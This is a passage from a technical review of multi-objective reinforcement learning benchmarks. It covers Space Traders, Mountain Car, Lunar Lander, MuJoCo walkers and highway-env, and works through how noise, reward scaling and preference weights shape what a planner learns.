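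A user might want the cheapest plan that succeeds at least 60% of the time. A planner that applies this threshold to each situation separately rejects the option with a 50% chance of success. It pays 50 in one situation and 30 in the other, and spends 35 on average. But the planner can accept the 50% option and still meet the threshold overall if it pays 30 in the other situation. The overall success rate is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7, and the average cost falls to 27. The right choice in one situation therefore depends on what the planner would have done in the other, even though it never meets both in the same episode.

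### How noise changes the result

Ding, Vamplew and colleagues looked for a way to make agents choose the right route in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (2025; preprint 2024). They trained each agent 20 times for 20,000 episodes and counted how often it ended with the right policy.

The baseline agent did so once. In 13 runs it went out indirectly and came back directly, and in four it took the indirect route both ways. In the other two it went out indirectly and teleported back, which succeeds only 85% of the time. The exact calculation above allows only one of these routes, so the others must come from errors in the estimates.

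The learning rate was 0.01, so each new outcome moved an estimate by 1% of the gap. An estimate of this kind never settles. For a simple running average of successes with true rate $p$ and learning rate $\alpha$, the standard deviation is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,p(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.9$ this is 0.021, slightly more than the distance to the threshold. A policy that really succeeds 90% of the time would therefore appear to miss the threshold about 17% of the time, and one that succeeds 85% of the time would appear to meet it about 12% of the time.

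Such errors would matter much less with a weighted sum. A small error could only make the agent confuse two actions with nearly equal weighted values, so it would lose little by picking the wrong one. Under TLO, an error of 0.03 is enough to make the agent teleport when the user would have ruled that out.

Some errors also become permanent. In one run that Vamplew and colleagues examined, the estimate for the direct return dropped below the threshold after about 13,500 episodes. By then the agent was exploring very little, so it rarely tried that route again and the estimate never recovered.

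*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) identified another problem, value function interference. If an action sometimes leads to one outcome and sometimes to a very different one, its Q-value moves towards their average, which may have a utility unlike that of either. Ding and colleagues point out that noise can cause this interference. When an agent keeps switching its choice of a later action, the Q-value of the earlier action blends two policies.

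To reduce the noise, Ding and colleagues repeated the training with a learning rate that fell steadily to zero. The baseline agent then settled on the indirect route out and the direct route back in all 20 runs, so its one earlier success had been luck.

### Three attempted repairs

The number of runs out of 20 that ended with the right policy was:

| Method | Task | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
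|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original | 1 | 0 |
| Redesigned rewards | Original | 10 | 20 |
| Redesigned rewards | Extra state | 0 | 0 |
| MOSS | Original | 15 | 20 |
| MOSS | Swapped times | 0 | 0 |
| Policy-options | Original | 14 | 20 |
| Policy-options | Swapped times | 13 | 19 |
| Policy-options | Extra state | 10 | 20 |

The first repair leaves the algorithm alone and changes the rewards. Failure now earns −1 on the success objective instead of 0, which moves the equivalent threshold from 0.88 to 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The direct outward leg has an average success reward of −0.1, and the agent remembers this when it reaches the second planet. A direct return then adds up to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which is too low, while an indirect return gives 0.9. The agent correctly returns by the indirect route. (The sums are only approximate. Going directly both ways really averages 0.62, but that is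 also below 0.76.)

This works only if the penalty is immediate. Ding and colleagues added one state that delays the penalty for failing on the direct outward route. With this delay, the agent's remembered success reward at the second planet is zero again, and the agent repeats its earlier mistake. A designer would have to know where every delayed failure can occur to choose rewards that avoid this.

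The second repair, an algorithm called MOSS, tries to count the missing trips. It records how often the agent reaches each state and what it earns on average in the episodes that never get there. For an action $a$ in state $s$, it uses

$$\mathbf{U}(a) = p(s)\big(\mathbf{P}(s) + \mathbf{Q}(s,a)\big) + \big(1-p(s)\big)\mathbf{E}_{\text{not } s}$$

where $p(s)$ is the share of episodes that reach $s$, $\mathbf{P}(s)$ is the average reward collected by then, and $\mathbf{E}_{\text{not } s}$ is the average return of the episodes that miss $s$. If 90% of ships reach the second planet, the direct return now has a success value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the agent rejects it.

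MOSS found the right policy in 15 of 20 runs with a constant learning rate and in all 20 with a falling one. Its lead over the redesigned rewards at the constant rate could easily be chance, since each method had only 20 runs. But Ding and colleagues then swapped the time penalties of the two legs, so that the best policy was to take the indirect route out and the direct route back, with a mean outcome of (0.9, −15.5). MOSS still chose the direct route out and the indirect route back in 15 of 20 runs with the constant rate and in all 20 with the falling one.

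Exploration leads agents to the wrong route because MOSS counts every training episode, including those in which the agent tried a risky outward route just to learn about it. Some of those ships never arrive, so $p(s)$ stays below 1 even when the agent's preferred policy always reaches the second planet. A direct return passes only if $0.9\,p(s)$ is at least 0.88, so the agent rejects it if more than about 2.2% of ships are lost on the way out. Collecting the statistics in a separate phase, from the preferred policy alone, did not solve the problem, according to Ding's thesis, *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022).

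The third repair removes the decision at the second planet by having the agent commit to one of the nine complete policies at the start of each episode. The agent learns the average outcome of each policy. Across the three versions of the task, this policy-options method was right in 59 of 60 runs with a falling learning rate, but in only 37 with a constant one. This comparison is the clearest evidence about the effect of noise, because the agent no longer makes local decisions that could explain the failures. In one run, the estimate for the policy of going directly both ways rose above the threshold twice after a lucky streak, although its true success rate is 0.81.

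### Would a user accept a random choice?

The target policy is also out of reach for an agent that uses preference weights. Vamplew and colleagues show this on a graph, and a short calculation that is not in their papers proves it. Suppose the ship takes the indirect route both ways on a third of trips, and teleports out and returns indirectly on the rest. The mean outcome is

$$\tfrac13(1,-22) + \tfrac23(0.85,-8.5) = (0.9,-13)$$

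This mixture is as safe as the target policy and 1.5 units faster, so whatever the weights, at least one of its two policies must score higher than the target. An agent that weighs success against time will choose one of those two policies or teleport both ways, depending on how much weight it gives to success.

The mixture also raises the question of whether the target is really the best the user can get. Vamplew and colleagues mix the same two policies in proportions of 0.35 and 0.65 and get (0.9025, −13.225), which is better than the target on both objectives. The user needs a success rate of only 0.88, however, so she can go further than they did. With proportions of 0.2 and 0.8, the outcome is

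$$0.2\,(1,-22) + 0.8\,(0.85,-8.5) = (0.88,-11.2)$$

That meets her threshold exactly and saves 3.3 units per trip, or 23%. It is also easy to carry out, because both policies take the indirect route back and the agent randomises only the outward leg.

A company that sends hundreds of ships and looks only at its totals should probably accept the mixture, though its trips would vary more in length. The standard deviation of the time is 6.3 units for the mixture and 4.5 for the target policy. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a fishing company that needs a good average catch, but for which a huge catch would cause storage problems and a tiny one would leave customers unhappy. They suggest maximising SER within a limit on how much episodes may vary.

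A customer who sends a single parcel has a different objection. Before the draw, her parcel has an 88% chance of arriving, but four times out of five the draw puts it on a ship with an 85% chance, which is less than she asked for. If she wants every ship to have at least an 88% chance when it leaves, direct out and indirect back is the right answer. A threshold of 0.88 could apply either before or after the draw, so a tester has to specify which before marking either answer wrong. Ding and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, arguing that some applications require them.

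### Methods that avoid the problem

An algorithm can avoid this mistake by postponing the choice of return route. It keeps the values of all three return routes at the second planet, combines them with the three outward routes, and applies the user's threshold to the nine totals at the start. Bryce and colleagues' search algorithm, MOLAO\*, works this way when the transition probabilities are known. Van Moffaert and Nowé developed a learning version, Pareto Q-learning, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (2014).

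At the second planet, the agent must then remember which total it chose, and Vamplew and colleagues note that existing algorithms don't always handle this when transitions are random. The sets can also grow quickly. If an action may lead to five states with ten worthwhile options each, the algorithm must consider 100,000 combinations.

The problem is easier if the model is known and randomisation is acceptable. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2007) gave an algorithm that finds a strategy meeting several probability requirements at once, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. The strategy may need both randomisation and memory.

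Policy-search methods adjust the whole policy to improve the utility of its average outcome, so they never make a separate decision at the second planet. They naturally produce policies that randomize between actions, and in Space Traders they might well reach something like the 0.2 and 0.8 mixture. However, Ding and colleagues cite newer work in which such policies usually became deterministic during training. They also describe K-learning, a 2024 method that bases each choice on the entire history of the episode. It finds the right policy in most runs of these tasks, but the memory it requires grows exponentially with the number of states.

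Telling the agent more about the user is unlikely to help. Ding and colleagues expect an agent that keeps the same rule for picking actions to fail in random environments, even if its neural network takes the user's threshold as an input so that one network can serve every user.

### From two steps to larger tasks

Space Traders is a counterexample that proves a method can fail, and the variants with swapped times and an extra state prove that two of the repairs can fail too. It does not indicate how often the failure would occur in a larger task or how much it would harm the user.

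Success on Space Traders is also weak evidence that a method will work on larger problems. The policy-options method succeeds by trying every policy, which is feasible because three actions in two states give only $3^2 = 9$ policies. Ten states would give 59,049. In Deep Sea Treasure, also a toy problem, the submarine chooses among four moves on each of 51 squares (the treasure squares end the episode). That gives $4^{51}$ policies, or about $5 \times 10^{30}$, which is too many for any agent to try.

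How much trouble noise causes depends partly on the numbers in the task. Taking the direct route out and the indirect route back is correct only for thresholds above 0.85 and up to 0.9, so any threshold in that range is within 0.025 of some policy's success rate. Noise would cause less trouble in a task with wider gaps between success rates. On the other hand, these agents store each Q-value in a table, and the neural networks that larger tasks require would add further errors.

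Ding and colleagues conclude that Space Traders is not a sufficient benchmark for future work. They want larger environments where both rewards and transitions are random, preferably in MO-Gymnasium, in which several existing tasks are random only in their starting states.

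## What do Mountain Car, Lunar Lander and simulated walkers show?

Classic control tasks and simulated robots are much larger than Space Traders, because their states are continuous and an episode can last for hundreds of steps, but most of them are less random. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In Mountain Car, a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up speed. According to the Farama Foundation's *Classic Control* page for Gymnasium, all five tasks listed there start in a random state, and only Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm, also has noise on the agent's actions. The simulated walkers run on MuJoCo, a physics engine for robotics, and the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page describes their randomness as Gaussian noise added to a fixed starting state.

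The agent observes the random starting state before it moves, and nothing is uncertain afterwards. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page describes the task as a deterministic MDP with a randomly placed car. A planner with a copy of the simulator could therefore work out the whole run before its first move. These tasks can show whether a planner finds good trade-offs in continuous motion, but they hardly test how it handles risk.

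Cart Pole doesn't test trade-offs either, because the only goal is to keep the pole up. The Farama Foundation's *Classic Control* page for MO-Gymnasium lists multi-objective versions of Mountain Car and Lunar Lander, but none of Cart Pole.

### Mountain Car

The multi-objective Mountain Car has three objectives, according to the Farama Foundation's *MO-Mountaincar* page. Every step carries a penalty of 1 on the time objective. Pushing in reverse adds a penalty of 1 on the second objective, and pushing forward adds a penalty of 1 on the third. Coasting adds no further penalty.

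A push adds energy when it is in the direction the car is already moving. If the user cares mainly about time, the car should therefore push on every swing. If the user puts more weight on avoiding reverse pushes, the car should coast backwards and gain its energy on the forward swings, which takes longer. If the user puts more weight on avoiding forward pushes, it should do the opposite.

With some weights, doing nothing is best. Suppose an episode stops after 200 steps and a user weights the three objectives equally. A car that stays in the valley without pushing has a total penalty of 200 before weighting, so climbing out is better only if its steps and pushes add up to less than 200. A car that gets out in 120 steps by pushing on every one has a total of 240. Standing still would be better for this user, but a tester who counts only successful climbs would wrongly mark it as a failure.

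Agents in training also tend to get stuck standing still. Some variants of the task therefore add a reward for the car's speed, according to the Farama Foundation. This helps the agent learn but changes what the user is asking for.

In the continuous version, the planner chooses how hard to push the car. According to the Farama Foundation's *MO-Mountaincarcontinuous* page, the two objectives are time, with a penalty of 1 per step, and fuel, with a penalty of $a^2$ for a push of strength $a$ between −1 and 1. Two pushes at half strength use half as much fuel as one at full strength, so a user who cares about fuel should get a gentler, slower climb.

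As a rough guide, suppose the climb needs a fixed total amount of push. If $w$ is the weight on fuel, each unit of push costs

$$\frac{(1-w) + w a^2}{a},$$

which is lowest at $a = \sqrt{(1-w)/w}$. For $w = 0.8$, the best strength is 0.5. For any $w$ up to 0.5, it is full strength. About half the range of weights should therefore produce the same driving, and a tester who samples weights only from that half could mistake a perfect planner for one that ignores them.

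### Lunar Lander's rewards

In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft descends towards a pad that is always in the same place. At each frame the agent fires the main engine, fires one of two side engines or does nothing. The rewards below come from the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page and, for the vector version, its *MO-Lunar-Lander* page:

| Part of the reward | Standard version | Vector version |
|---|---|---|
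| Landing or crashing | +100 or −100 | +100 or −100 |
| Shaping: position, speed, tilt, leg contact | Added to the total | Separate objective |
| Main engine, per frame | −0.3 | −1 |
| Side engine, per frame | −0.03 | −1 |

Lunar Lander's shaping reward guides the agent during the flight. In *lunar_lander.py*, the source code of an older version, each frame's shaping reward is the change in a score that falls with distance from the pad, speed and tilt, and rises by 10 for each leg on the ground. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, whatever path the lander takes. A user who puts more weight on shaping is therefore asking for a gentle, upright finish near the pad, but not for a smoother flight.

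Fuel has little effect in the standard version. A comment in the source code puts the fuel cost of a landing by the built-in controller at about 30 points, which is 100 frames of the main engine, or two seconds. According to Neuromatch, which teaches a course with this task, moving from the top of the screen to a stop on the pad earns 100 to 140 points. With 20 points for the legs and 100 for landing, a good episode totals about

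$$120 + 20 + 100 - 30 = 210.$$

Suppose a more economical policy saves 20 of the 100 frames, which is worth 6 points. Crashing instead of landing lowers the score by at least 200 points, so the saving is worthwhile only if the policy raises the crash risk by less than 3 percentage points. A tester would need roughly 800 episodes per policy to detect a difference that small when about 10% of landings fail.

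In the vector version, the same saving is worth 20 points on the fuel objective. A user who weights landing and main-engine fuel equally should accept up to 10 percentage points of extra crash risk to get it. Reproducing the standard trade-off requires weights in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.3 : 0.03, or about 0.43, 0.43, 0.13 and 0.01 when rescaled to sum to 1. Equal weights therefore place far more importance on fuel than the original game's reward does.

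With even more weight on fuel, the best policy is to crash. If only landing and main-engine fuel affect the score and a landing takes 100 frames, it is best to let the lander fall whenever the weight on fuel is above two thirds. An experimenter who draws weights uniformly will include some users like this. They are useful for testing whether a planner follows the preferences it is given, but a real spacecraft owner is unlikely to want a crash to save fuel.

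### Wind that a planner can predict

Lunar Lander has some randomness even without wind. The craft starts with a random push, and in the older source code the terrain around the pad is random too. The agent doesn't observe the terrain, but this matters only if it lands away from the pad. The engines are also noisy. Each firing of the main engine delivers a random thrust along the craft's axis, between 50% and 150% of the average. This noise mostly cancels out over 100 firings, where the mean thrust has a standard deviation of only about 3%.

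Wind is off by default. When the experimenter turns it on, the sideways force at frame $t$ is

$$F(t) = P \tanh\big(\sin(2k(t+C)) + \sin(\pi k(t+C))\big), \qquad k = 0.01.$$

Here $P$ is the wind power, which defaults to 15 and has a recommended range of 0 to 20. The offset $C$ is a random number between −9,999 and 9,999. Turbulence twists the craft according to the same formula but has its own power setting and, in the source code, its own offset. The turbulence power defaults to 1.5, with a recommended maximum of 2.

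$C$ is the only random part of the formula, so once the simulator has drawn it, the wind is fixed for the whole episode. The wind also changes slowly, by at most about 5% of $P$ from one frame to the next, and its two sine waves repeat about every 6 and 4 seconds. For example, when $t + C = 50$ and $P = 15$, the force is 14.3. It is almost the same one frame later, but 100 frames later it is −10.4, a strong wind in the opposite direction.

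A planner can estimate the wind, which it can't observe directly, from how the craft's velocity changes. If it has the wind formula, it can also test the roughly 20,000 possible whole-number offsets against its observations, then predict the wind for the rest of the descent. A policy without the formula can still predict that the next frame's wind will be similar to the last frame's, provided it stores at least one earlier state.

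Lunar Lander's wind can push the craft one way for a second or more, so a planner that copes with it has shown that it can detect and correct a steady disturbance. This is a different skill from hedging against an unpredictable one. Independent gusts would be a different test because, like the slips in Frozen Lake, they can't be predicted from earlier ones, although their effects would largely cancel out over a few seconds.

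Older versions of Lunar Lander draw the wind offset only once, when the experimenter creates the environment, so the wind in each episode continues from where the last one stopped. Version 3 draws a new offset at every reset.

### A benchmark with changing physics

Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark called MORL-Generalization, in which the physics changes from one episode to the next. It has six tasks. The four based on Lunar Lander and simulated robots are:

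| Task | What varies | Best method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Gravity, wind, turbulence, power of both engines, starting position (2 numbers) | GPI-LS | 0.66 |
| Hopper | 4 body masses, damping of 3 joints, floor friction | MORL/D, adaptive weights | 0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 7 body masses, floor friction | MORL/D, adaptive weights | 0.28 |
| Humanoid | 13 body masses, damping of 17 joints | MORL/D | 0.41 |

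GPI-LS picks which preference weights to train on next, and MORL/D trains a population of policies for different weights. The best scores on the other two tasks were 0.37 on a grid with lava and 0.07 on the game Super Mario Bros.

The agent has to infer the physical settings. In the four tasks above, it receives the current state and its last two states and actions. This history is long enough to detect a force such as wind, but too short to average out the engine noise.

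Teoh and colleagues tested eight multi-objective algorithms, each with five training seeds. Training episodes used random settings. The tests used a fixed list, which for Lunar Lander included high gravity, strong wind, weak engines and a combination of several difficulties. For each setting $c$ they compared the trade-offs that the agent achieved, $\tilde{\mathcal F}_c$, with the best known trade-offs, $\mathcal F^*_c$:

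$$\mathrm{NHGR} = \frac{\mathrm{HV}_{\mathrm{norm}}(\tilde{\mathcal F}_c)}{\mathrm{HV}_{\mathrm{norm}}(\mathcal F^*_c)}$$

$\mathrm{HV}_{\mathrm{norm}}$ is hypervolume computed after rescaling every objective to between 0 and 1, so that objectives with large numbers don't dominate. When the true front is unknown, it is replaced by the best results of specialists, which are agents trained separately for each setting. A score of 1 then means only that the agent matched the specialists. The scores in the table are averages over the middle half of the results.

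The four environments' scores are hard to compare because hypervolume multiplies the objectives together, so they don't establish that Lunar Lander is the easiest. Suppose a single outcome is the best on every objective, and an agent reaches 90% of it on each. The agent would score $0.9^4 = 0.66$ with Lunar Lander's four objectives, but 0.81 with two. By this rough conversion, Lunar Lander's 0.66 is a good result, while HalfCheetah's 0.28 is poor because it corresponds to only about 53% on each of its two objectives.

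Teoh and colleagues also report the ratio of expected utilities, which gives different results. The ratio is 0.80 for the best method on Hopper but only 0.50 for GPI-LS on Lunar Lander. Neither measure tests whether a user's weights select the right trade-off from the agent's set.

One of the paper's experiments does bear on what the weights mean. Teoh and colleagues looked for the multi-objective policies that scored highest on the standard single reward for Hopper, a one-legged robot. On a normal floor, the best policy came from a high weight on speed, and the robot leaned forward. On a slippery floor, the best weights balanced speed with torso height, and the robot stayed upright. An agent trained only on the single reward learned one behaviour for all floors and did much worse in several settings.

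The experimenters conclude that there may be no single reward formula that suits every environment. But on any one floor, a perfect planner given the standard reward would by definition score at least as high on that reward as any other policy. The result is therefore better evidence that learning agents struggle to adapt than that the user's goal has to change with the floor. The comparison also favoured the multi-objective methods, because the experimenters could pick the best of many different behaviours for each floor afterwards. The single-reward agent got as many attempts but behaved the same way in each. Still, if a learned policy needs different weights on ice to do what the user wants, somebody has to adjust them, and the user may not know how.

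### Walkers: speed against energy

Simulated walkers usually trade speed against energy use. In MO-Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's *Available environments* page lists those two objectives for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner in a two-dimensional world, and adds jump height for Hopper. A user who puts more weight on saving energy should get a slower gait. If the user cares only about saving energy, HalfCheetah, which can't fall over, should stand still.

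Some researchers train agents on recordings instead of letting them practise. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced D4MORL, a set of such recordings. It covers five robots with two objectives each, and a three-objective version of Hopper. The recorded policies come from PGMORL, an evolutionary method that trains a separate policy for each of many trade-offs. According to *MODULI* (2024), the expert recordings use the policy closest to each preference, and the amateur recordings use a perturbed version of that policy with probability 0.65.

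That noise comes from the recorded player, not the environment, which makes it much easier to deal with. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found that simple imitation did better than the amateur recordings it learned from, apparently because it averaged out the noise in the actions. An agent can therefore do well on the amateur data without learning anything about risk.

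The same replication casts doubt on D4MORL as a test of preferences. The FairDICE method learns weights to balance the objectives fairly. Adema and colleagues found that an error in its code for the walkers gave every recorded action the same weight, so the program only imitated the recordings. The faulty version still appeared competitive with methods that take preferences as input, and the original developers had not noticed the error. Adema and colleagues suspect that the recorded policies for middling preference weights, such as (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), behave almost identically.

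This is only a hypothesis, and the fairness score favours balanced outcomes, which would help a method that blends all the recordings. Comparing the outcomes for each weight vector would be a fairer check. On the expert data for HalfCheetah, the corrected FairDICE did clearly beat plain imitation, so the weighting made a difference at least there.

The recordings may also set a low standard. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) criticises them as often suboptimal, because PGMORL tends to get stuck on locally good policies. Recent results support this. *Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) put a modern neural network into an existing preference-conditioned method and tested it on seven walking and swimming tasks. The modified method's hypervolume was about 35% higher than PGMORL's and 132% higher than the unmodified method's. On Ant, a four-legged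 robot, it took 100,000 training steps to match the final result PGMORL reached after 48 million. PGMORL remained better on Swimmer.

Much of the gain came from training the network to predict the whole distribution of weighted returns instead of just the average. A planner could use this distribution to avoid bad outcomes, but Momba chooses actions by the average alone, so the distribution doesn't make it more cautious. Štafa and colleagues also found gaps in the trade-offs for two of the robots, so some users would have to accept a trade-off close to the one they prefer.

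Chen and colleagues improved preference-conditioned policies in another way, by training them on many reward functions besides the user's weighted sums. The method did especially well when the agent had seen few preferences in training. Like Momba, it improved the quality and range of behaviour in tasks that are predictable once they have begun.

### Adding noise

An experimenter can make these tasks less predictable by disturbing the agent's actions, as in Acrobot, by pushing the robot at random moments, or by changing masses or friction at each reset, as Teoh and colleagues do. According to the Farama Foundation, Gymnasium lets users supply their own description of a MuJoCo robot, so changing masses or friction doesn't require a new simulator. Removing noise is also useful. Minecart has a deterministic version, and the planning library plangym has a version of Lunar Lander with a switch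 that turns off the engine noise.

The amount of noise needs to be set carefully because it can change which of a walker's gaits is better, even for a user who cares only about speed. Suppose a fast gait earns 2 points per step for speed and a slow gait earns 1, over 1,000 steps. Without noise, the fast gait earns 2,000 points and the slow gait earns 1,000. If random pushes knock over the fast walker with probability 0.002 per step and a fall ends the episode, its episodes last about 430 steps on average and earn about 865 points. The slow gait still earns 1,000 if it never falls, so it is better for this user. With a probability of 0.001, the fast gait earns about 1,265 and is the better choice, although it falls in 63% of episodes.

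Many users would find that rate unacceptable, but they can't express this directly through weights on speed, height and energy. Under those weights, the only penalty for a fall is the loss of later rewards. The experimenter should therefore make falling a separate objective, much as Lunar Lander does with crashing. HalfCheetah has no falls to penalise, so noise can slow the robot down but can't create a trade-off between speed and safety.

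Nobody has an exact Pareto front for the walkers, even without noise, so testers have to compare a planner with the best agents trained so far. Wind and random pushes can be unpredictable, but unlike another driver, they don't react to what the agent does.

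## Which trade-offs and uncertainties does the highway-env driving simulator expose?

The traffic in highway-env reacts to what the planner does. Edouard Leurent developed the simulator for tactical driving decisions, such as when to overtake. Built-in controllers handle the steering and pedals.

In the standard task described on the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, a planner drives one car on a four-lane highway with 50 other cars for 40 seconds or until it crashes. Once a second, it picks one of five actions: move one lane left, move one lane right, speed up, slow down or carry on. It can only target speeds of 20, 25 or 30 m/s, so it can't choose to drive slower than 72 km/h, however cautious the user is.

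### The preference settings

The experimenter expresses a user's preferences through these settings:

| Setting | Default | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | −1 | On a crash |
| High speed | 0.4 | In full at 30 m/s, falling to 0 at 20 m/s |
| Right lane | 0.1 | In full in the rightmost lane, falling to 0 in the leftmost |
| Lane change | 0 | At each lane change |
| Rewarded speeds | 20 to 30 m/s | Sets the range for the speed reward |

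The default user cares much more about speed than about lanes. Slowing from 30 to 25 m/s lowers the reward by 0.2 a second, six times as much as driving one lane further left does.

The lane-change setting may have no effect. In an older release of the Farama Foundation's source code, which has the same defaults, the reward adds up only the collision, lane and speed terms. A tester who sets a penalty for lane changes to represent a passenger who gets carsick could wrongly blame the planner for ignoring the penalty.

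### How the other cars drive

The other cars follow two standard traffic models, one for speed and one for lane changes. The Farama Foundation's *Behavior* page gives the formula for the first, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). A car's acceleration is

$$a - a\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - a\left(\frac{g}{d}\right)^{2}, \qquad \text{where} \quad g = d_0 + v\left(T + \frac{\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

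$v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $d$ the distance to the car ahead and $\Delta v$ the speed at which it is approaching that car. The driver speeds up when below $v_0$ and eases off as the distance shrinks towards the desired gap $g$. By default, $a$ is 3 m/s², $b$ is 5 m/s², $d_0$ is 10 metres and $T$ is 1.5 seconds. With these values, a driver doing 22 m/s behind a car at the same speed has a desired gap of 43 metres.

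The second model, MOBIL, determines when a driver changes lane. Once a second, she checks whether the new lane would let her accelerate by at least 0.2 m/s² more than her present one. She stays in her lane if the change would force the car behind her in the new lane to brake harder than 2 m/s². She also counts other drivers' gains and losses in acceleration, multiplied by a politeness setting $p$. Suppose a change would raise her acceleration by 0.5 m/s² and lower that of the driver behind by 1 m/s². She changes lane if $p = 0$ but stays if $p = 0.5$, because the net gain is then zero.

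The default is $p = 0$, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*. Drivers with this setting are selfish but still careful. For example, by the formula above, a driver doing 22.5 m/s will move in front of a planner's car doing 30 m/s only if she is more than about 100 metres ahead. The planner's car is therefore unlikely to be cut off suddenly, and much of the danger comes from its own manoeuvres.

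### What is random and what is only hidden

At the start of an episode, the simulator places the planner's car first, then places each other car in a random lane about 21 metres (plus or minus 10%) ahead of the previous one. According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*, each of these other cars gets a random speed between 70% and 80% of the speed limit, or 21 to 24 m/s on this road. That speed is also the driver's desired speed for the whole episode.

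All the traffic starts ahead of the planner's car and has a target speed above 20 m/s. A cautious planner can slow down and let most of it pull away. At 30 m/s, the planner's car gains about 300 metres on the traffic in 40 seconds and passes roughly 15 of the 50 cars.

The simulator also draws each driver's exponent $\delta$ from the range 3.5 to 4.5. The planner can't observe $\delta$, but its value makes little difference. On an open road at 90% of her desired speed, a driver accelerates at 0.93 m/s² with the lowest exponent and 1.13 m/s² with the highest. The exponent doesn't affect the gap she wants, so the default traffic has no tailgaters.

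Nothing else is random. The code that moves the cars draws no random numbers during an episode, and the road is 10 kilometres long, so no car reaches the end. If a tester repeats an episode with the same seed and actions, the traffic will behave the same way. The planner is uncertain because it can't see the exponents, the desired speeds, when each driver will next consider a lane change, or the more distant cars. By default, it observes only five cars including its own, according to EnvPool's documentation.

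For more varied traffic, an experimenter can use a simpler driver model in the same source code, which randomises how strongly each driver reacts to speeds and gaps, from half to one and a half times the normal strength. The code also defines an aggressive and a defensive driver. When a gap is too short, the defensive driver brakes four times as hard as the aggressive one for each missing metre.

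In the older release, the highway task randomises each of the other cars after creating it, which overwrites the settings that distinguish aggressive drivers from defensive ones. A tester who asks for either type therefore gets the same mix of drivers. Calling the simulator's `change_vehicles` function after the reset avoids this, because it rebuilds the drivers without randomising them.

### How much risk the default reward accepts

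Before returning the reward, the simulator rescales it so that the worst possible step scores about 0 and the best scores 1. If $c$ is the size of the collision penalty, a step with an unscaled reward of $r$ scores

$$\frac{r + c}{c + 0.5}.$$

With the default collision penalty of 1, each second without a crash in the right lane earns 1 point at 30 m/s and 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73, at 20 m/s. Over 40 seconds without a crash, the faster driver gets 40 points and the slower one 29.3.

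Suppose that driving fast leads to a crash halfway through the episode with probability $p$, which leaves the driver with about 20 points. Driving fast is then worth $40 - 20p$ on average. This exceeds 29.3 if $p$ is below about 0.53, so the default user would accept a crash in about half of all episodes. She would accept a 27% chance of a crash even to drive at 30 instead of 25 m/s.

For other collision penalties, the highest acceptable chance of crashing halfway is $0.8/(c+0.5)$. The last column gives the same limit with rescaling turned off:

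| Collision penalty | Score for a safe, slow second | Accepted chance of a crash | Without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 53% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 32% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.93 | 15% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 8% | 80% |

To bring the accepted chance down to 1%, the experimenter would have to raise the penalty to about 80.

The last column looks strange because rescaling also adds a bonus for every second the car survives, and this bonus makes up most of the reward lost in a crash. Without it, 20 fast seconds followed by a certain crash earn about 9 points, while 40 safe seconds at the lowest speed earn only 4. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page states that scaling and shifting the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. That is true when every episode has the same length, but not when a crash can cut one short. The same page implies this by explaining that negative rewards might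 encourage an agent to crash early.

Discounting makes the driver accept even more risk. Suppose driving at top speed carries the same chance of a crash every second. Without discounting, the default user would accept a chance of up to about 1.6% a second. The training example on the Farama Foundation's *Getting Started* page uses a discount factor of 0.8, so the agent gives little weight to anything more than a few seconds away. This raises the limit to about 7% a second. At that rate, a driver would crash in roughly 95% of 40-second episodes.

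The developers did not intend the default weights to describe a sensible driver. They write on the *Rewards* page that choosing a reward that leads to realistic driving is a hard problem, which the project does not address. They prefer a simple reward and hope that good habits will emerge from it. For example, they don't reward keeping a safe distance, because an agent should learn to do so in case the car ahead brakes. But in the standard task the car ahead never brakes at random, so a planner that can predict its behavior has less reason to keep back. An agent that tailgates may be following its reward perfectly, so a tester has to choose weights that represent a real user before judging whether the planner follows that user's preferences.

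### The same weights in MO-Highway

The standard highway-env computes the separate parts of the reward at every step and returns them with its diagnostic information. MO-Gymnasium's version, MO-Highway, returns these parts as the reward, in a list with entries for speed, right lane and collision. MO-Gymnasium also has a faster variant, MO-Highway-Fast.

Copying the default weights from one version to the other can change the user's preferences. If the list holds the raw values, with −1 for a crash, a weighted sum of them has no bonus for survival, so the default weights would favour a certain crash halfway over a slow, safe drive, as in the last column of the table. The experimenter would need a collision weight of 20 instead of 1 to restore the accepted risk of 53%. Scaled to add up to one, the preference weights would be about 0.02 for speed, 0.005 for the right lane and 0.976 for collisions.

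A user who gives equal weight to speed, lane position and avoiding crashes would accept a 98% chance of crashing halfway through the drive in order to go at top speed. This is because speed and lane position earn points every second, while a crash counts only once. If a tester spaces the weights evenly, almost all the simulated users will be reckless, and the tester will learn little about how the planner serves careful ones. It would be better to decide how much risk each user accepts and calculate the weights from that.

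### Overtaking, merging and crossing

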